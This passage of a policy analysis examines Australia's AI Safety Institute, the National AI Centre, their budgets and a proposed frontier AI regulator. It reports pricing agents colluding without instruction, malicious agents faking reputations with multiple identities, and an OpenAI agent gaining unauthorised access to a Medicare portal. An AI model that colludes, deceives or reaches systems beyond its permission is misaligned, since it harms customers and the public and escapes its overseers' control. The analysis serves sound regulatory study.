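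This is harder when the agents work for different companies. Suppose a shop's pricing agent raises a price by a dollar and a competitor's agent does the same. Each detects that the other has matched the increase, so both carry on. Customers pay more, although nobody told the agents to collude and they never exchanged a message. A shop that checked only its own agent might see nothing wrong. The researchers therefore suggest that companies whose agents share a marketplace agree on common rules, pool their monitoring data and use automatic cut-outs that trip when prices move together suspiciously.

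The open internet may have no common rules. One malicious agent can register four identities that vouch for each other to earn a good reputation, much as a seller can buy fake reviews. Registers that tie each agent to its owner would help, but little of that infrastructure exists. Until it does, a cautious organisation can restrict its agent to narrow tasks, though this makes the agent less useful.

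The report lists what can go wrong, who could prevent it, and which failures nobody can currently prevent. It does not measure how often these failures happen, so it is more useful for planning than for deciding which risk to tackle first.

The centre published its own version on the same day. *When AI agents interact*, by Solomon (2026), who manages the centre's guidance, explains the three settings with everyday examples, such as an agent placing an order with a supplier's agent. It advises organisations to test their agents together, agree on rules with partners before their agents interact, and assume that strangers' agents might attack or manipulate theirs. It also advises them to limit what an agent on the open web can reach inside the organisation.

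This is sensible advice, and Solomon did not play down the risks. However, one step would be hard for the bookkeeping firm to follow. Solomon told organisations to set up their agents to use agreed standards for connecting with others, but the researchers had found that the infrastructure for checking such standards was not widely established. The post is also only a summary, and the fuller guidance on AI agents that the centre promised in it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

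### Adoption and independence

The August report shows the main advantage of the arrangement. A business could read the short version on a site it might already use, and a specialist could read the full one. But this was an easy case, because advice on using agents safely also helps the centre promote their use.

The centre would have more difficulty passing on a finding that businesses should stop using a popular product. Its task is to increase adoption, so it would have a reason to soften or delay the warning. This is an inference from the centre's role, and there is no evidence that it has happened. The best protection would be for the institute to publish its full findings every time, as it did in August, so that anyone could compare them with the centre's version.

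Whether it would feel free to do so depends partly on the department, which houses both bodies. In the newsletter article *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, journalist Cam Wilson complained that the institute "sits inside government" and "has no real powers". Ayres told senators that the UK and Canadian institutes also sit within departments, and that he had no doubt his own officials would give him "frank and fearless advice". The comparison is reasonable, and the UK institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos shows that a body inside a department can publish findings about a leading company's model.

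Frank advice to a minister can stay private, though, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources has other interests in the companies whose models the institute may test. When it briefed ministers for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 1 April 2026, it listed encouraging the company's investment in Australia as its first aim. It consulted both the institute and the centre on the briefing. The memorandum with Anthropic rules out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions. But publishing an unflattering test result is not a regulatory decision, and the department would still have to weigh it against the investment it wanted.

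## Money, critics and a proposed regulator in 2026

How much the institute can publish depends largely on how much testing it can afford. When the ministers launched the plan, they put the institute's budget at $29.9 million. In its February submission to Charlton, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The $0.1 million difference is presumably due to rounding. An article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, gave the figure as $29.4 million, which looks like a mistake.

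The department's figure averages about $7.5 million a year, but Dudley-Nicholson reported that only $3.5 million was for the first financial year, which was more than a third over when the ministers announced the institute. That leaves about $26.3 million for the next three years, or nearly $8.8 million a year. The later funding of $7.9 million a year is about a tenth lower, even before inflation.

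The institute would not be large even at its peak. If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $8.8 million would pay for 35 people, provided the institute spent nothing on computing or commissioned research. Only one of its four teams tests models. By comparison, the UK institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to the British Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

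### Comparing the budgets

ADM+S converted the budgets of three foreign institutes into Australian dollars. The British institute's funding comes from the UK's 2025 spending review, which set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, so the institute's average yearly funding is given as a range.

| Institute | Funding (Australian dollars) | Period | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
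| Australia | $29.8 million | Four years from 2025–26 | $7.5 million |
| Canada | About $50 million | Five years | $10 million |
| Singapore | About $11 million | Each year | $11 million |
| United Kingdom | About $460 million | Three to four years | $115–153 million |

Dudley-Nicholson gave similar numbers, $120 million a year for the UK and $50 million over five years for Canada, without naming the currency. Her headline had Australia trailing its "global peers", though the only large gap is with the UK, whose institute has at least 15 times as much money as Australia's. Canada spends about a third more than Australia, and Singapore about 50% more. Canada has a larger population, so Australia spends slightly more per person than Canada.

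Population is a poor guide to what an institute needs, though. A model costs as much to test in Canberra as in London, and a country of 28 million pays as much as a larger one for computing power and for staff whom AI companies also want to hire. An institute with Australia's budget has to choose what to test. It could leave the most expensive work, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, to the British, and concentrate on what foreign institutes have little reason to check, such as how a chatbot handles questions about Australian welfare payments. That would be a sensible use of the money, but it would also leave Australia relying on its partners for knowledge of the gravest risks, a dependence that Greg Sadler had warned about.

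ADM+S also compared the institute's budget with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI spends the equivalent of the institute's four-year budget in less than half a day. Examining a model is far cheaper than building one, which makes the gap less alarming, but it still shows how easily companies can outbid the institute for staff.

The National AI Centre is harder to compare. The plan placed the $17 million AI Adopt Program under the centre, but that money pays for help to smaller firms and is not a measure of the centre's running costs.

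### The dispute in the Senate

A few weeks after Kate Conroy's appointment, David Pocock raised the institute's budget at Senate estimates, where senators question ministers and officials about spending. He asked why the institute would receive so little compared with its British and Canadian counterparts. According to Dudley-Nicholson, he said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI and cited their concerns about democracy, society and jobs.

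Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was only one part of a three-part plan. He said the department was still recruiting, and that the foreign institutes it was using as models were also "going to get stronger and better over time".

Ayres mostly defended the institute's place in government, but Pocock's complaint was about its funding. The comparison with Canada supports Ayres on funding, but the comparison with Britain does not. He may be right that the institute will grow, but under the budget he was defending, its funding falls after the fourth year, so the government would have to approve more money for that growth.

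Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, has argued for spending up to $100 million a year on the institute, about 13 times the present average. That would bring Australian spending close to Britain's. It is doubtful that the institute could use that much in the short term, because specialists are scarce and the department took about six months to get a general manager in place. The case for a larger budget became stronger later in the year, when the government began planning for compulsory evaluations.

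### The government changes course

In April 2026 the government was still relying on existing laws to regulate AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026), which answered a Senate committee's November 2024 report, compared AI to electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology. By then the institute had replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails.

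In a July speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national standards for AI with the force of law. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this "a significant policy pivot". Data centres would face rules on energy use, and AI companies would have to compensate Australian creative workers. Albanese warned against handing control of the country's sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies". The government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

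Ayres and Charlton issued the accompanying release, *AI in Australia's interests*, with Albanese, but the government chose a new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, rather than their own department, to lead the work. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the office would coordinate the design of the standards and bring together AI work across government.

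That second task overlaps with the institute's job of helping agencies coordinate their responses to AI risks. An office close to the prime minister can settle disagreements between departments more easily than a branch of one department can. But the institute, unlike the office, has people who can test models, so the simplest arrangement would be for the office to coordinate policy and the institute to supply the evidence.

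The ministers' consumer safety priorities, released the following week, mostly concerned what the plan calls downstream harms. They included safety at work and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses data about a customer to set the price. Fraser (2026), writing for ADM+S, welcomed the "renewed energy" and counted the appointment of the institute's general manager as a milestone. Both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to the law firm article *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026).

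According to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the government by email on 10 September.

### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of how the government prepared for and responded to the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, named the institute as a collaborator, along with the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare and welfare payments. They did not mention the National AI Centre, which is unsurprising for a review of cyber incidents.

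The terms of reference also show why the institute could have done little to prevent the incident. PM&C described the system as a "non-public OpenAI model", and the institute cannot examine an unreleased model without the company's consent. Even much more funding would not have given the institute a right to examine this model or to be told what the model had done. OpenAI had known of the incident since August, and no AI-specific rule required it to report sooner.

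The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. It did not release the findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI incidents. The public therefore cannot judge how well the existing arrangements worked, including the institute's part in them.

The third recommendation asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, so the government could accept it and still decide against such reporting. Albanese went further the same day and promised to make notification compulsory.

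To address companies' reluctance to report, the review also asked the government to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, similar to the "Limited Use" rules in Australian cybersecurity law. Those rules restrict how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyber incident, so that asking for help does not mean handing over evidence for a prosecution. Suppose a developer found that its agent had tried a government password and failed. The attempt would have caused no harm and outsiders might never discover it, but it would be useful to know about. The developer is more likely to report it if the report cannot easily be used as grounds for a fine.

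The review also asked the Attorney-General's Department to work with the federal police, Home Affairs and other agencies to consider changes to criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would be hard to do when an agent acts without instructions. The difficulty would instead be deciding which steps were reasonable. A court would need evidence of what careful developers do, which the institute's specialists could give.

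### Six duties and a regulator

Albanese announced the regulator on the same day. It would enforce standards on all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026), and could impose what he called "significant penalties". Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, listed six duties that the government would consider. Companies would have to:

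- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond as the government updates its standards and rules.

The new duties apply only to the companies that build the most capable models. The earlier mandatory guardrails would have applied to AI in high-risk settings, whether or not the model was at the frontier, so a hospital or a bank might have had to comply.

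The last duty on the list also partly answers Charlton's objection that AI rules quickly go out of date. Parliament can put a lasting duty in the Act and leave the technical standards to a body that revises them. The regulator could then change a required test without waiting for new legislation. Parliament could just as easily have taken this approach in November 2025, and the political conditions seem to have changed more since then than the legal argument has.

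Albanese had promised legislation in July, two months before the government heard from OpenAI, so the Medicare incident does not explain the whole change. But it probably explains why the duties on developers were so specific and why a regulator came with them. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the package as the government's response to the incident.

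OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee in October and said the company would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). He added that OpenAI now had extra monitoring, so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. Reporting was the easiest duty for the company to accept, since it had already apologised for its handling of the disclosure. We can therefore infer little from Kwon's support about how OpenAI would receive outside evaluators or a new criminal offence.

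Toby Walsh thought penalties for companies would not be enough and wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. "It's almost impossible to fine them enough," he told The Guardian. His objection has some force against a fixed fine, which a very large company can treat as a business expense, but less against a fine set as a share of worldwide turnover or an order to stop offering a model in Australia. The government has not yet said which of these penalties the regulator could use.

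It is also uncertain whether the proposed law would have covered the June incident. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the incident would have breached the rules. Coverage would depend largely on how Parliament defines operating in Australia. If the duties apply to each model a company sells there, they might not cover an experimental agent that reaches an Australian website from a foreign laboratory. If they apply to the company, OpenAI would have had to report the agent's conduct because it sells other products to Australians.

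### Who would do the evaluating

The duty to allow independent evaluation matters most to the institute, because it could turn a request for access into a right. But neither Bot Mutiny's report of Albanese's announcement nor Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) names an evaluator or mentions whether the institute will join the regulator, stay in the industry department or receive more money. White's second article refers to "third-party" evaluation, which could mean evaluation by a public body or a private firm.

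The institute is the obvious candidate because it has a testing team, an understanding with Anthropic, and agreements that give it access to British and Canadian methods. The obstacle is its budget, which the government set for an advisory role. If six companies each released three major models a year, the institute's entire $8.8 million would provide less than $500,000 for each evaluation and leave nothing for advising regulators. The institute also could not choose when to do the work, because the companies decide when to release their models.

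Private evaluators would cost taxpayers less if the developers paid them. However, an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, so Ed Husic's remark about companies marking their own homework would still apply, though less strongly. The institute could set the tests and repeat a sample of them to check the results, which is probably its most realistic role on its present budget. A third possibility is to accept the UK institute's evaluations, which would avoid duplication but would make an Australian law depend on work that another government could stop or keep secret.

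In its October letter to Albanese, the parliamentary committee proposed the more demanding step of placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts could see a model like the one involved in June, which an evaluator who waited for a public release would miss. But they would come to depend on the company for information and daily cooperation, so the government would need to rotate them or have someone else check their reports.

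The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This would give the government leverage only if companies want to train there. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee's final report, in November, supported frontier training in Australia and recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use. A share of that capacity would help the institute, which has to pay for computing and staff from the same small budget.

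The government will have to decide how close the institute should be to the regulator, whoever evaluates the models. Merging them would let the testers work alongside the people with legal powers and would take the institute out of a department that also tries to attract AI investment. But companies might then stop talking freely to the institute. Anthropic agreed to technical exchanges with it when it had no power to issue fines, and may be more guarded if that changes. Keeping the institute separate would preserve those conversations, but the law would then have to specify when it may pass a company's information to the regulator. Protections like those in the review's recommendation on disclosure could settle that, if they covered the institute.

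### What would change for the centre

The proposed duties would leave most of the centre's work unchanged. The bookkeeping firm with its payment agent is not a frontier developer, so it would have no new obligations, and the six practices would remain voluntary. But the firm might get better answers from its supplier. The practices include asking for evidence that somebody has tested the system, and the supplier could cite a published safety framework in reply. A framework describes how a developer intends to manage risk, but does not show how a particular model performed. The firm would need the evaluation results for that, and the six duties do not include publishing them. If the developers or the regulator released those results, the centre could turn them into useful advice.

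The parliamentary committee seems to want more of what the centre already does. *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, Dynamic Business' report on the committee's more than 40 recommendations, says that small and medium firms want to use AI but lack the money and capacity. The committee asked for programmes and awareness campaigns to show businesses how AI might benefit them. It also asked the government to work with unions and industry so that workers share in the gains. Dynamic Business does not say which agency would run the programmes, but the centre has the contacts and the website. The recommendations are not binding on the government, which has yet to decide whether to pay for them.
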